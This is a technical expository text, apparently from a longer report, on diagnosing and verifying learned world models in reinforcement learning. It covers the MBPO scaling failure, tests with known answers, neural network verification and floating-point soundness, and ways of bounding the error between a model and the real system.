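The best-documented failure of a training program around a world model involves MBPO, the algorithm that branches short rollouts from real states. Janner and colleagues had tested it on robot tasks from OpenAI Gym. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) reimplemented it with one-step rollouts and confirmed that their version matched the original on six Gym tasks. They then ran it on fifteen tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics simulator and includes similar robots. On six of these tasks, or seven by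 their later count, MBPO ended up no better than a random policy. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), the model-free algorithm inside MBPO, learned all six without the synthetic data.

They tried several remedies, including changes to the critic and to the model, but none worked consistently, and they concluded the performance gap was fundamental. A second paper, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025), traced most of the gap to two choices in how MBPO trains its model.

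To study the model separately from the failing policy, they trained SAC on humanoid-stand, in which a simulated human figure has to stand up. They saved its transitions and gradually fed them to MBPO's networks. The rewards lie between 0 and 1, and many of the recorded ones were well above zero, but the networks predicted rewards close to zero.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil traced the reward errors to the scale of the outputs. MBPO's networks predict the next state and the reward together, with one loss for both. MBPO rescaled the networks' inputs to a standard size but not the targets they had to predict. Suppose a model is trained on plain squared error. If its prediction is off by 10 for a joint's speed and by 1 for the reward, the speed adds 100 to the loss and the reward adds only 1, so training mostly reduces the speed error. MBPO's actual loss is more complicated, because each network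 also estimates its own uncertainty. But when Barkley and Fridovich-Keil rescaled every target using its average and spread in the data, the error in the predicted rewards fell almost to zero.

The low rewards ruined the policy through the critic, which estimates future reward. Synthetic transitions made up 95% of each training batch, so the few correct rewards in the real transitions had little influence. The critic learned to predict no reward for almost any action, so training did not favor one action over another. In some earlier runs, the critic's estimates had fallen to around minus 100 million, although no reward in these tasks is negative.

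With rescaling, MBPO improved on humanoid-stand but still did worse than SAC. The other cause was that MBPO's networks predicted the change in the state instead of the next state. A perfect model could use either, because adding the change to the current state gives the next one. On humanoid-stand, however, predicting the change made the networks' predictions much less certain, and switching to the next state reduced this uncertainty. Neither modification was enough by itself, but together they allowed MBPO to beat SAC on five of the seven failed tasks, three with a humanoid and two with a four-legged robot, without losing its good results on Gym.

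MBPO still failed on the two tasks with a one-legged hopper. It matched SAC on one of them when Barkley and Fridovich-Keil removed the ground-contact sensor. The sensor's reading jumps when the foot lands, but MBPO's networks can predict only a smooth, single-peaked range of outcomes, which is a capacity error that rescaling cannot remove.

The evidence for the repair is stronger than the evidence for the diagnosis. The comparison with SAC used six training runs per task. A separate experiment covered every combination of the two modifications on each task, with three runs per combination, and showed that both were necessary. But the detailed study of what went wrong focused on humanoid-stand, and the plots of predicted rewards and uncertainty each show a single run. It is still unclear why predicting changes works well on the Gym tasks but badly on these.

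Two descendants of MBPO use uncertainty to avoid bad synthetic data. M2AC keeps the half of the transitions on which the ensemble agrees most and lowers their rewards according to the remaining disagreement. MACURA, the method from *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, rejects any transition above an uncertainty threshold. Neither did better than a random policy on humanoid-stand until it received the two modifications. A mistake in the networks' shared training code can push all their predictions in the same direction, so disagreement between them is a poor way to detect it. Lowering the reward cannot help when the predicted reward is already too low. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested both methods with one-step rollouts and did not tune them extensively, so other settings might have done somewhat better.

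### Bug, design flaw or fitting error

MBPO's code had no bug when judged against the published algorithm. Two separately written programs produced matching results on Gym, so a coding mistake in one of them is unlikely to explain the near-zero reward predictions. Each of these predictions was a fitting error, but that label does little to identify the cause. The same networks predicted the rewards well from the same transitions once the program rescaled the targets, so neither network size nor the amount of data was the obstacle.

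Training a model on an unscaled loss is best described as a design flaw. For example, if an engineer training a spring model records position in millimetres instead of metres, the squared position error becomes a million times larger, and training favours position over everything else. The program follows its specification in both cases, but the resulting model depends on a choice of units that has nothing to do with the spring. Similarly, a correct Euler program can use a step that is too long for the system it simulates.

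The repair was more like fixing a bug than shortening an Euler step. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil changed how the program prepares its targets, which added almost no computation, and the change also worked on four tasks besides the one they had developed it on. An engineer who believed that all the model's errors were fitting errors would have had no reason to check the code that prepares the targets.

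No single way of scaling is correct for every model, which is another reason not to call the original choice a bug. When Singh trained models of ANYmal D from scratch, the program divided each part of the state by its spread in the data, much as the repaired MBPO does. This gave body tilt and vertical speed far less weight than the original developers' fixed scales did. Singh considers this lower weighting one of two likely reasons the policies trained in those models could not walk, but did not repair the program to check.

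The MBPO failure also differs from model exploitation, because these policies scored badly both in the model and in reality. On the Gym tasks, Janner and colleagues took underestimated rewards as a sign that the policy was not exploiting the model. That inference was reasonable, but a model can underestimate rewards so badly that it is useless for training, and a safety test that looked only for overestimates would miss this.

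### Hand-written rules around the network

Many systems use ordinary code for part of the prediction. *MBRL-Lib* (2021), which describes a software library for model-based reinforcement learning, notes that the original code for PETS, an earlier planning method, used handcrafted input transformations and a reward function supplied by the programmer. Such code has a specification in the usual sense, and a bug in it can mislead a policy even if the network's predictions are perfect.

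Suppose a walking robot's rollout should end when its body tilts by more than 60 degrees. If the program measures the tilt in radians but compares it with 60, the rule never applies, because no tilt exceeds about 3.14 radians. A policy could then collect rewards while the robot lies on its back. In the generated rollouts, this bug would look like the network's failure to learn to recognize falls.

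The Robotic World Model had a learned fall detector, but Singh found that it failed because the released recording contained no falls. Three models fitted to that recording ended at most about one in 500 imagined episodes with a fall, yet policies trained in them fell in every test in a separate physics simulator. Someone looking only at the rollouts could not tell this fitting error from the mistake with radians, but a programmer could find the radians mistake by reading one line of code.

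A penalty can fail even when it is coded correctly. In another of Singh's experiments, the program subtracted a penalty for disagreement between the networks. The penalty was too large for these networks, and the policy learned to end the imagined episode at once. Episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1. If walking earns 1 per step and the penalty is 1.5, for example, each further step loses 0.5, so the best policy is to fall over immediately.

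The paper describes that penalty as subtracting the variance of the networks' predictions, but the code subtracts their standard deviation. Doubling the disagreement therefore quadruples the penalty in the paper but only doubles it in the code. The paper's first author confirmed to Singh that the developers had intended what the code does, so anyone who reported a bug because the code didn't match the paper would have been mistaken. A mismatch between a program and its description shows that one of them is wrong, but only the people who chose the rule can decide which.

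Some models keep a physics program as their core and train a network only to correct it. The core's equations are known, so refinement tests work on it, but the correction can mask a bug in the core when the whole model is tested. Suppose the core of a spring model uses a spring constant of 0.9 instead of 1, and the network learns to add the missing 0.1·q for positions q between −1 and 1. The combined model then fits all the data. If the designer has made the correction fade to zero outside the recorded range, the model predicts a pull of 2.7 instead of 3 at position 3. Testing the core before adding the network would expose the bug.

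Imposing a physical rule on the network's output can help if the rule is exact. ANYmal D's state includes the direction of gravity as a vector of length 1. Rescaling the predicted vector to that length reduced the error after 368 steps by 3.5%. Singh also forced the predicted joint angles to agree with the predicted joint speeds, and the error more than doubled. The relation between angles and speeds holds only approximately at 50 steps per second, so a correctly programmed rule can still add an approximation error.

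### Tests with a known answer

Jakeman and colleagues propose a recovery test for neural networks, in which training on data from a known model should return that model. This test can expose many of these mistakes. Writing the artificial data to a file and loading them with the same program as real recordings tests the loading code as well as the training step. In the spring example with the mismatched pushes, the known model has a motor coefficient of 0.1, but the trained model has a coefficient of 0. Sensor noise can't explain the difference, because the artificial data contain no noise.

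For larger networks, comparing predictions is better than comparing weights, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the output. The known answer can also include noise. Singh ran this kind of test on artificial data with known randomness, which showed that the loss was driving σ towards zero.

Whether this test reveals a bug depends on the artificial data. If the pushes change only slowly, the previous push is almost the same as the current one, and the trained model looks nearly correct despite the bug. If the known model produces states and rewards of similar size, MBPO's unscaled loss might also pass the test. To catch it, the tester would need artificial rewards between 0 and 1 and much larger state changes, and choosing such data requires some idea of what could go wrong. Correct training code can also stop at poor weights, so a failed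 recovery does not prove there is a bug. No test of this kind can detect a bug in the source of the real training data, because the artificial data do not come from it.

Comparing two programs can locate a mistake more precisely. Singh rebuilt the Robotic World Model and, before training anything, checked that its outputs, all seven parts of its loss and the gradients for 106 groups of weights matched the released code exactly. Running the released weights through the rebuilt program later exposed the late commands in the evaluation. But agreement alone would not have exposed the faulty loss for σ, because both programs contained it. *TTrace* uses the same idea for training spread across many processors. It compares intermediate results with those of a trusted program and calculates how much difference rounding alone could cause.

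When engineers have no trusted program to compare against, they need a rule that correct code must obey. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) argues that no single rule can catch every silent bug, because the correct result depends on the function and how a program uses it. But some functions have reliable checks. For example, a tester can check a gradient by changing one weight slightly and measuring how much the loss changes. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) describes TrainCheck, a tool that infers such rules automatically and checks for violations during training.

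Running a trusted policy inside a learned model can reveal a problem even when the model's prediction errors are low. Singh took a policy that walked reliably in a physics simulator and ran it inside the models trained from scratch. One of these models had the scaling problem, yet it predicted the robot's motion more accurately than the released model at 1, 8 and 100 steps. The policy fell in 39% of imagined episodes in that model and in none in the released model. A team building its first model of a robot may not yet have a policy it trusts enough to run this test.

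## What can be proved about the network and the program that runs it

A test covers only the cases that somebody runs, whereas a proof can cover every case of a precisely stated claim. For a learned world model, there are three separate claims to prove:

1. The training program implements its algorithm.
2. The running program computes the function that the weights define.
3. That function has a stated property on every input in a region.

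Proving that the training program is correct, that the trained network has some property, and that the program running the network is correct are separate tasks, and none of these results implies another. A bug in the training program may produce poor weights, but an engineer can still prove a property of those weights, because the proof depends only on their values. A property proved of the network's mathematical function may not hold for the running program if that program loads the weights in the wrong order.

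### The training program

Proving the first claim requires a written definition of the loss and the update rule, and a proof that the program calculates every gradient correctly. Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill did part of this in 2017 with Certigrad, a training system written in Lean, which is a proof assistant like the Coq system used for the verified spring simulation. They proved that the gradients Certigrad samples are correct on average, and trained a small image model with the system. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the program ran with rounded numbers. No comparable proof seems to exist for PyTorch or TensorFlow.

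Such a proof rules out wrong gradients, but not a badly chosen loss like the one that drove the Robotic World Model's predicted randomness to zero.

### One neuron

Research on the third claim has advanced much further, under the name neural network verification. Suppose an object slides along a track, and a tiny network predicts its next position from its current position x:

f(x) = x − 0.5·max(0, x − 1)

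The term max(0, x − 1) is a single ReLU neuron. The object starts between 0 and 3, and an engineer wants to prove that the predicted next position is always between 0 and 2.5. This is a partial specification. Testing a thousand starting positions would not prove it, because infinitely many would remain untested.

Interval arithmetic covers them all at once by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. If x lies in [0, 3], then x − 1 lies in [−1, 2], the neuron's output in [0, 2], and half of that output in [0, 1]. Subtracting a number in [0, 1] from a number in [0, 3] gives a result in [−1, 3]. This range is correct but too wide to prove the property. Its lower end comes from combining x = 0 with a neuron output of 2, which occurs only at x = 3. Interval arithmetic doesn't track that both terms depend on the same x.

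Splitting the input range at x = 1 and simplifying the formula on each side solves the problem. Below 1 the neuron outputs zero, so f(x) = x, which runs from 0 to 1. Above 1 it outputs x − 1, so f(x) = 0.5x + 0.5, which runs from 1 to 2. The exact output range is therefore [0, 2], and the property holds. Splitting alone is not enough, because interval arithmetic on the original formula still gives [0, 3] for x between 1 and 3.

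Neither range constrains where the real object goes. If it slides from 3 to 5, the proof is still correct, but the model's prediction is wrong by 3.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if it can prove every true one. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete. Splitting every neuron into active and inactive cases makes it complete for ReLU networks, but a network with 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these cases.

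The leading verifiers avoid most of these splits by bounding each neuron's output between two straight lines. For x between 0 and 3, max(0, x − 1) is at least x − 1 and at most 2x/3. Substituting the first line gives f(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5, which is at most 2. Substituting the second gives f(x) ≥ 2x/3, which is at least 0. These lines give the exact range without any split. Using zero as the lower line would give an upper limit of 3, so the verifier searches for better lines and splits a neuron only when the bounds are still too loose.

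### Many steps

A policy trained in a world model depends on whole rollouts, so a useful proof has to cover many steps. Reachability analysis does this by calculating the set of states that the model can reach after each step. The simplest method uses the interval calculated for one step as the input to the next.

| Steps | Exact range | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 2] | [−1, 3] |
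| 2 | [0, 1.5] | [−2, 3] |
| 10 | [0, 1.002] | [−10, 3] |

The model's predictions cluster between 0 and 1, while the calculated interval gets one unit wider at every step. Better methods replace intervals with shapes that record how two quantities vary together. A verifier can also treat ten steps as one network with ten copies of every neuron, but then it has ten times as many neurons to split. When a policy chooses the actions, each step also includes a copy of the policy's network.

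A proof about one step sometimes covers any number of steps. The model maps every position in [0, 3] to a position in [0, 2], which lies inside [0, 3], so a prediction that starts in [0, 3] stays there at every later step. Engineers call such a region invariant. Finding one is easy here, but for a robot it may require a separate search, and a suitable region may not exist.

### The scale of current proofs

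A yearly competition is a good measure of what verifiers can handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

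The 94% is weak evidence about large models, because nearly a third of the problems come from one benchmark for classifying sentences, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters. Kaulen ran a harder test for another benchmark, giving α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties of image classifiers. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of the properties overall and on 14% of those for one network.

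The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but the number of parameters is a poor measure of difficulty. In some of the 18 problems for that network, only one pixel of the image can change. Problems that cover every state in a bounded space use far smaller networks. For example, in the cersyve benchmark, the task is to determine whether a control system that starts in a safe region always stays there. Its systems have two to six state variables, and its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

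The problems closest to a learned world model come from a benchmark called LSNC-ReLU, which combines a controller for a simulated drone with a small network that predicts the drone's motion. The verifier has to prove that a quantity similar to energy falls at every step, which would show that the drone settles down. The benchmark's network has 275 parameters, while the humanoid's video model has 1.4 billion, about five million times as many. Its designers trained the motion network to imitate known equations because a network made only of ReLU neurons is easier to verify than sines and cosines. A proof therefore applies only to the network, and the original equations could still behave differently.

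Image models are also difficult because the engineer has to express the property in terms of pixels. In one benchmark, one network generates camera images of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier checks that the estimated distance agrees with the requested one. These networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, which makes the input region much easier to search. Even if the verifier proves that the distances agree, a person looking at the generated image could see the vehicle at a different distance.

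Two of the competing tools, NNV and CORA, can also analyze a network controller together with the system it controls over many steps. The competition problems test single calculations, so the scores don't show how many steps these tools can handle. For larger networks, NNV offers a statistical method, but its guarantees hold only with a stated probability, and an optimizer might find the exceptions.

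### The exact network and the deployed one

Most of these proofs assume that the network computes with exact arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, NNV and CORA among the verifiers that make this assumption. Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, and (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0. Computing (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives the correct answer, 1. The result of a long sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions, which varies between processors and software libraries and sometimes between runs.

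The second claim therefore has to mean that the program's output stays within a stated distance of the exact function, not that it equals the function. For the one-neuron model in single precision, that distance is less than 0.0000002. The model never increases the distance between two positions, so the total rounding error after 100 steps is below 0.00002. The engineer's upper limit of 2.5 leaves plenty of room for this error, but a limit of exactly 2 would leave none.

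Verified claims often leave little room for numerical error. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used a complete verifier called MIPVerify to check whether small changes to an image could change the class predicted by each of two image classifiers. They looked for images that only just passed, then searched for an allowed change that altered the predicted class when the program ran. They tried 64 images with each of five ways that PyTorch can carry out the calculation, and 82 of the 320 combinations contradicted the verifier. The fastest and least accurate of the five methods accounted for 32 of those.

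CROWN, a looser verifier, was less vulnerable. It proved the property for 29 of 32 ordinary images of handwritten digits but for none of the borderline versions, because its bounds were too wide. But wide bounds don't guarantee that a verifier's claims are correct, since Jia and Rinard could make CROWN's claims fail too when they designed the network themselves.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, conclude that verifiers should check the deployed program rather than the exact function. They call a verifier practically sound only if its bounds contain every output that the deployed program could produce. Interval arithmetic that rounds every bound outwards always contains the exact result. But they prove that these bounds can exclude the result of a program that adds the same numbers in a different order, even if those numbers are constants.

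Szász and colleagues also built digit classifiers whose behaviour changed with the precision or order of the arithmetic. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at another. All ten verifier setups they tested missed this change and the most difficult of three changes that depended on order. Four setups detected the second most difficult, but the researchers attribute these detections to luck.

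These networks show that a proof about the exact function can be useless if an untrusted person supplies the weights, but not that ordinary training produces such weights. The borderline images are more relevant to a world model because Jia and Rinard found them by searching over inputs alone, and a policy optimizer also searches over inputs.

Both groups describe ways to avoid the problem. Interval bounds hold for the deployed program if it always performs its operations in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and intermediate results to widely spaced values, so that the program can round away any small error. Each solution limits the proof to particular software or a particular kind of network.

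### A certificate that includes rounding

Murray provides a proof that covers the rounded calculation for classifiers made of fully connected layers. It establishes only one property, again that small changes to the input don't change the class.

With exact arithmetic, the check is simple. Let m be the gap between the highest score and another class's score, and let L be the gap's Lipschitz constant, the most it can change per unit of change in the input. If m is greater than L·ε, no input within distance ε can close the gap. This argument fails for the deployed program, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the exact network's L and subtracts two allowances for rounding:

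computed gap − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

E₁ limits the rounding error at the original input, and E₂ limits it at every input within distance ε. Both come from a calculation that moves through the network one layer at a time. If the error entering a layer is at most D, the error leaving it is at most

D_new = α·D + β

where α is roughly the most that the layer can stretch a difference, and β is the rounding that the layer adds. The certifier must also rule out overflows like the one in Feldt's brake simulator, because the formula doesn't hold after one.

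The next table gives the percentage of test inputs the method certified in single precision. In the last column, the method uses a double-precision run of each network to tighten the allowances.

| Task | Exact arithmetic | With rounding | With rounding, after measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
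| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

Accounting for rounding makes little difference on most tasks. It matters more for the photographs because their pixel values are large compared with the changes the certificate must cover, so the rounding allowance takes up more of the gap. Each check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds. At 16-bit precision, which many large models use to save memory, the allowances are so large that the method certifies nothing.

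Murray also tested whether these allowances are needed. An earlier certifier by Tobler and colleagues ignores rounding in the network, but its cautious estimate of L might have left enough room for rounding errors. On three normally trained image classifiers, a search found false certificates only when ε was about two millionths or less, and none at the usual values. Murray then altered the digit classifier's weights to make its rounding errors much larger. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but at least 24 of the 9,549 certificates were now false. For the photographs, at least 370 were false. The new certifier rejected all of these false certificates.

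Rounding therefore seems to be a minor danger for ordinary weights at the distances people care about, but a certifier that ignores rounding can't detect when the weights are not ordinary.

The layer-by-layer error formula doesn't require the network to be a classifier, so it could also bound the rounding error in a network that predicts positions. But the proof covers only activations that add no rounding error of their own, such as ReLU. Many world models use smoother activations or other kinds of layers, which would need additional error terms.

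### What a proof still takes on trust

Tobler and colleagues had a machine-checked proof for their certifier, which calculates with exact fractions. The theorem was true, but it was about a network with exact arithmetic, so it would be a mistake to apply it to a network that rounds. The false certificates did not expose a bug in the certifier.

Murray formalized the network's layers, the rounding rules and the new check in Rocq (formerly Coq). The proof assumes some standard facts about matrices and the usual rules for rounding. A separate program issues the certificates, and nobody has proved its roughly 2,000 lines of Python correct. Murray compared the program's exact-arithmetic part with the output of Tobler's certifier on three networks, and the results matched, which is good evidence but not proof that this part is correct.

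Anyone who relies on such a certificate must also trust the Python system, the libraries that multiply matrices, the compilers that built them and the processor. These can silently break the proof's assumptions. For example, TensorFlow replaces extremely small single-precision numbers with zero, so Murray ran the networks with a different library. For programs written in C, CompCert removes the need to trust the compiler, because it is a compiler with its own machine-checked proof. But large networks usually run on graphics processors with the manufacturer's libraries, for which no compiler with such a proof is available.

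Verifiers can have bugs too. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools at least once gave a wrong answer or claimed a counterexample without supplying it. The winner did so once, and a tool called Agate did so 955 times. Agate's developer found a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. One benchmark for catching such mistakes uses networks built from 100 logic problems with known answers.

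A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, although even this depends on rounding. The organizers used one fixed version of the software for these checks, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could come out differently elsewhere. When a verifier reports that no counterexample exists, there is nothing to run. One remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof, so that a much simpler program can check it. For the one-neuron model, the proof of the upper limit takes one line:

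f(x) ≤ x − 0.5·(x − 1) = 0.5x + 0.5 ≤ 2

Checking this line doesn't require trusting the search that found it. The organizers hope eventually to require such proofs from every tool. The proofs could be very long for a large network, and a proof written for exact arithmetic would still not account for rounding.

### The weights as a specification

Nobody can write down the correct weights before training. But once training has finished, the saved weights and the network's design define one exact function. This function does not depend on any program that runs it, so it can serve as the program's specification. Bugs can then be distinguished from approximation errors as clearly as in the hand-written spring simulator.

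The refinement test also works here, with numerical precision in place of the time step. If the program that loads the one-neuron model drops the −1 inside the neuron, it computes x − 0.5·max(0, x), which gives 1.5 at x = 3 instead of 2. Switching from single to double precision makes the rounding unit about 500 million times smaller but leaves the error of 0.5 unchanged. Murray's search for false certificates shows that the approximation error in real networks shrinks as precision increases. The search found false certificates at values of ε up to about 0.009 with 16-bit numbers, about 2 × 10⁻⁶ in single precision, and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ in double precision.

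As with the Euler program, the specification has two layers: the exact function, and the chosen precision and order of operations. The classifiers that Szász and colleagues built could fail almost completely in a program that followed its arithmetic rules perfectly, and that failure was a very large approximation error. A program that was supposed to use double precision but used single would have a bug, even if its answers were almost the same.

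The repairs differ in the same way as before. Higher precision reduces rounding error but uses more memory and time. Restoring the −1 requires correcting one line, without new data or retraining. The missing −1 would be a bug even if the real object moved from 3 to 1.5 and the faulty program therefore predicted that move better than the correct program did.

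## Bounding the gap between the learned model and the real system

A proof about a trained network applies to the real system only if there is also a bound on how far that system departs from the network's predictions. Under a model-error bound ε(x, u), the real next state lies within ε(x, u) of the predicted one for every state x and action u in a stated region. A verifier can then check the policy against every system that the bound allows. If the policy passes and the bound holds, the policy is safe on the real system.

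The verifier needs only the weights, the policy and ε. ε is harder to find because it depends on how the real system behaves, including in states nobody has measured. Engineers can obtain it in several ways, each relying on a different assumption about those states.

### Checking every system the bound allows

The one-neuron model of an object on a track maps every position between 0 and 3 to one between 0 and 2. If the real object always ends up within 0.1 of the prediction, its next position lies between −0.1 and 2.1. The real object therefore stays below the engineer's upper limit of 2.5. It may still cross the lower limit of 0, because the model predicts that an object at 0 stays there, and the real object could end up slightly lower.

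Reachability analysis extends this to several steps. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial for control engineers, calls the resulting sequence of ranges a forward reachable tube. Adding ε at every step makes the tube contain the real system's path as well as the model's. For the object on the track, the range after ten steps is about −1 to 1.2. The bound of 0.1 must hold everywhere in the tube, so the engineer also needs it for positions below 0.

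The upper end of the range moves inward because the model halves the difference between any two positions above 1. Below 1 it preserves differences, so the errors add up. The total error after n steps is at most e·(1 + K + … + K^(n−1)), the earlier formula for smooth systems, where K is the largest factor by which a step multiplies differences. The table shows this bound for e = 0.01 and three values of K.

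| Differences multiplied per step by | Error after 10 steps | Error after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 |

With K = 0.9, the error stays below 0.1 however long the rollout lasts. With K = 1.1, the model would have to be about 116 times as accurate for the error to be below 0.1 after 50 steps. Changing the controller may be easier, because K depends on both the model and the policy, and a policy that steers back towards a planned path makes differences shrink. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) trains a model and a tracking controller to keep the tube around the plan narrow. In that paper, ε grows with distance from the training data, so the best plans stay near states where the model is accurate.

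### Interval Markov decision processes

For random systems and longer tasks, a verifier can divide the state space into cells and build an interval Markov decision process. For each cell and action, this model gives lower and upper limits, such as 70% and 85%, on the probability of moving to each other cell. A program then looks for the strategy with the best chance of success when the probabilities at every step are the worst the intervals allow.

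*Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) built such processes from networks that predict the next state, with normally distributed noise added to each prediction. The method bounded each network between linear functions on every cell, calculated the intervals, and repeatedly split the cells that contributed most to the uncertainty. The largest test had five state variables and networks with five hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The task was to reach a target region without entering an obstacle. The final process had about 15,000 cells and took about two hours to build and solve on a laptop processor. For starting states in a large part of the space, the strategy was guaranteed either to succeed almost always or to fail almost always.

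These guarantees apply to the network plus the chosen noise. The intervals account for the size of the cells and the looseness of the linear bounds, but not for the difference between the network and the real system that produced its training data. If that difference is larger than the noise allows for, the real system may fail from a cell marked safe. Widening the intervals to include ε, a bound on the difference, would fix this if ε is known.

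### Dense samples and a Lipschitz constant

The most direct way to find ε is to measure the model's error at many points and limit how quickly it can change between them. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, use the formula

ε = L·b + e

where e is now the largest error at any training point, and b is the greatest distance from any point in the region to the nearest training point. L is the Lipschitz constant of the error function, the real next state minus the predicted one.

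Suppose L is 2 and the engineer can accept an error up to 0.1 above the training error. Every point must then lie within 0.05 of a sample. If distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, each sample covers a cube with sides of 0.1, and covering a unit cube in k dimensions takes 10^k samples. Straight-line distance, which Knuth and colleagues use, takes more samples when k is above 1. The spring's position, velocity and push make three dimensions, so 1,000 samples are enough. The Doom experiment summarized each frame with 64 numbers, which would take 10^64 samples.

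The number of samples needed depends heavily on L. With L = 0.2, a single sample at the centre would cover the whole cube. L is small when the network's errors vary slowly, so a well-trained model can have a useful bound even with sparse data. Knuth and colleagues showed this with a simulated quadrotor that had six state variables and six controls. They trained the network on 9 million samples taken near hover, used another million to estimate L at about 0.22, and obtained an ε of 0.134.

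Their planner accepts only states and controls close enough to the training data for the bound to apply. It also checks at every step that the controller can correct the error from the previous one, which keeps the quadrotor within ε of the plan for any length of flight. This correction requires at least as many controls as state variables, so the method would not work for many robots. In 100 flights, the quadrotor strayed from its planned path by at most about 0.01. When a planner ignored the limits of the data, the same kind of controller missed the planned paths by more than 10 on average.

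L is unknown for an unknown system, so it has to be estimated. The method draws many batches of sample pairs, records the steepest change in error within each batch, and fits a statistical distribution whose upper end serves as the estimate. It then adds a margin meant to make the estimate large enough with a probability of 97.5%. The full method needs three such constants, so the probability that all three are large enough is about 93%. That figure is exact only as the batches become infinitely large, and it assumes independent samples and a deterministic system.

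No finite set of samples can rule out a sharp spike in the model's error between the sampled points. Contact is an obvious place for a spike, because the real outcome changes abruptly at the edge of a handle while a smooth network's prediction does not. The error's Lipschitz constant L may then be very large or not exist, and an estimate from pairs of samples that miss that edge would be far too low.

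### Gaussian processes with a bounded norm

Besides its prediction μ(x), a Gaussian process gives an uncertainty σ(x) that grows away from the data. Under certain assumptions, the true function f satisfies

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·σ(x)

at every x in the region at once, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The multiplier β depends on the measurement noise, the amount of data, δ and a number B. B is an upper limit on the norm of f, which measures how large and how wavy the function is relative to the kernel, the formula that the process uses to judge how similar two inputs are.

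*Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues, 2022) includes this error in the intervals of a Markov decision process, so its guarantee is meant to cover the unknown system, unlike Adams and colleagues' guarantee. The method classifies each starting cell as one from which the system meets the requirement, one from which it doesn't, or undecided. For a nonlinear system with only two state variables, the calculation used 2,000 measurements and 16,384 cells and took 91.2 hours, most of which went into bounding the prediction and its error in each cell.

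The weak point is B. Jackson and colleagues calculate it by dividing the function's largest absolute value by the square root of the kernel's smallest value. They suggest that the largest value could come from a Lipschitz constant, which would bring back the previous method's assumption. Their formula also doesn't account for how quickly the function varies, and it can be badly wrong. With the common squared-exponential kernel and a length scale of 1, a function that falls smoothly from 1 to −1 across an interval of length 0.1 can have a norm of about 20, but the formula gives a limit of about 1. When B is that much too small, the proof of the error bound doesn't apply.

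SafeOpt is an algorithm that tunes a system by trying only settings that a bound of this kind marks as safe. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports that SafeOpt easily tried unsafe settings when B, its limit on the norm, was wrong. When the limit was very cautious, SafeOpt could no longer show that any new setting was safe and stopped exploring. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), engineers cannot currently derive a valid limit from the knowledge they typically have. Switching to a Lipschitz constant may not help much, since *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) describes it as similarly difficult to estimate.

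### Bounds from recorded errors

Engineers can avoid both constants by making ε just large enough to explain the errors they have recorded. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) does this for a network with 16 hidden neurons that predicts the pressure in a hydraulic unit. It adds adjustable uncertainties to the network and enlarges them until the reachable tube contains every measured pressure. The tube was wider than one built from a physics-based model of the same unit because it also had to cover the network's fitting errors. However, a tube that contains all past measurements may not contain future ones.

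Conformal prediction uses the gaps measured in past runs to bound the gap in the next run with a chosen probability. Suppose an engineer runs a policy 99 times and records the largest distance between the predicted and real states in each run. If a 100th run takes place under the same conditions, its largest distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so there is at least a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the first 99. The engineer uses that value as the radius of a tube around the model's predictions.

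The method requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, as with independent runs from one unchanging distribution. The method needs no Lipschitz constant, norm or access to the weights, so it works as easily for a video model with billions of parameters as for one neuron. The radius also covers a whole run, so there is no need to add up errors step by step. However, the guarantee allows one run in ten to leave the tube, by any distance.

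### When the policy chooses the inputs

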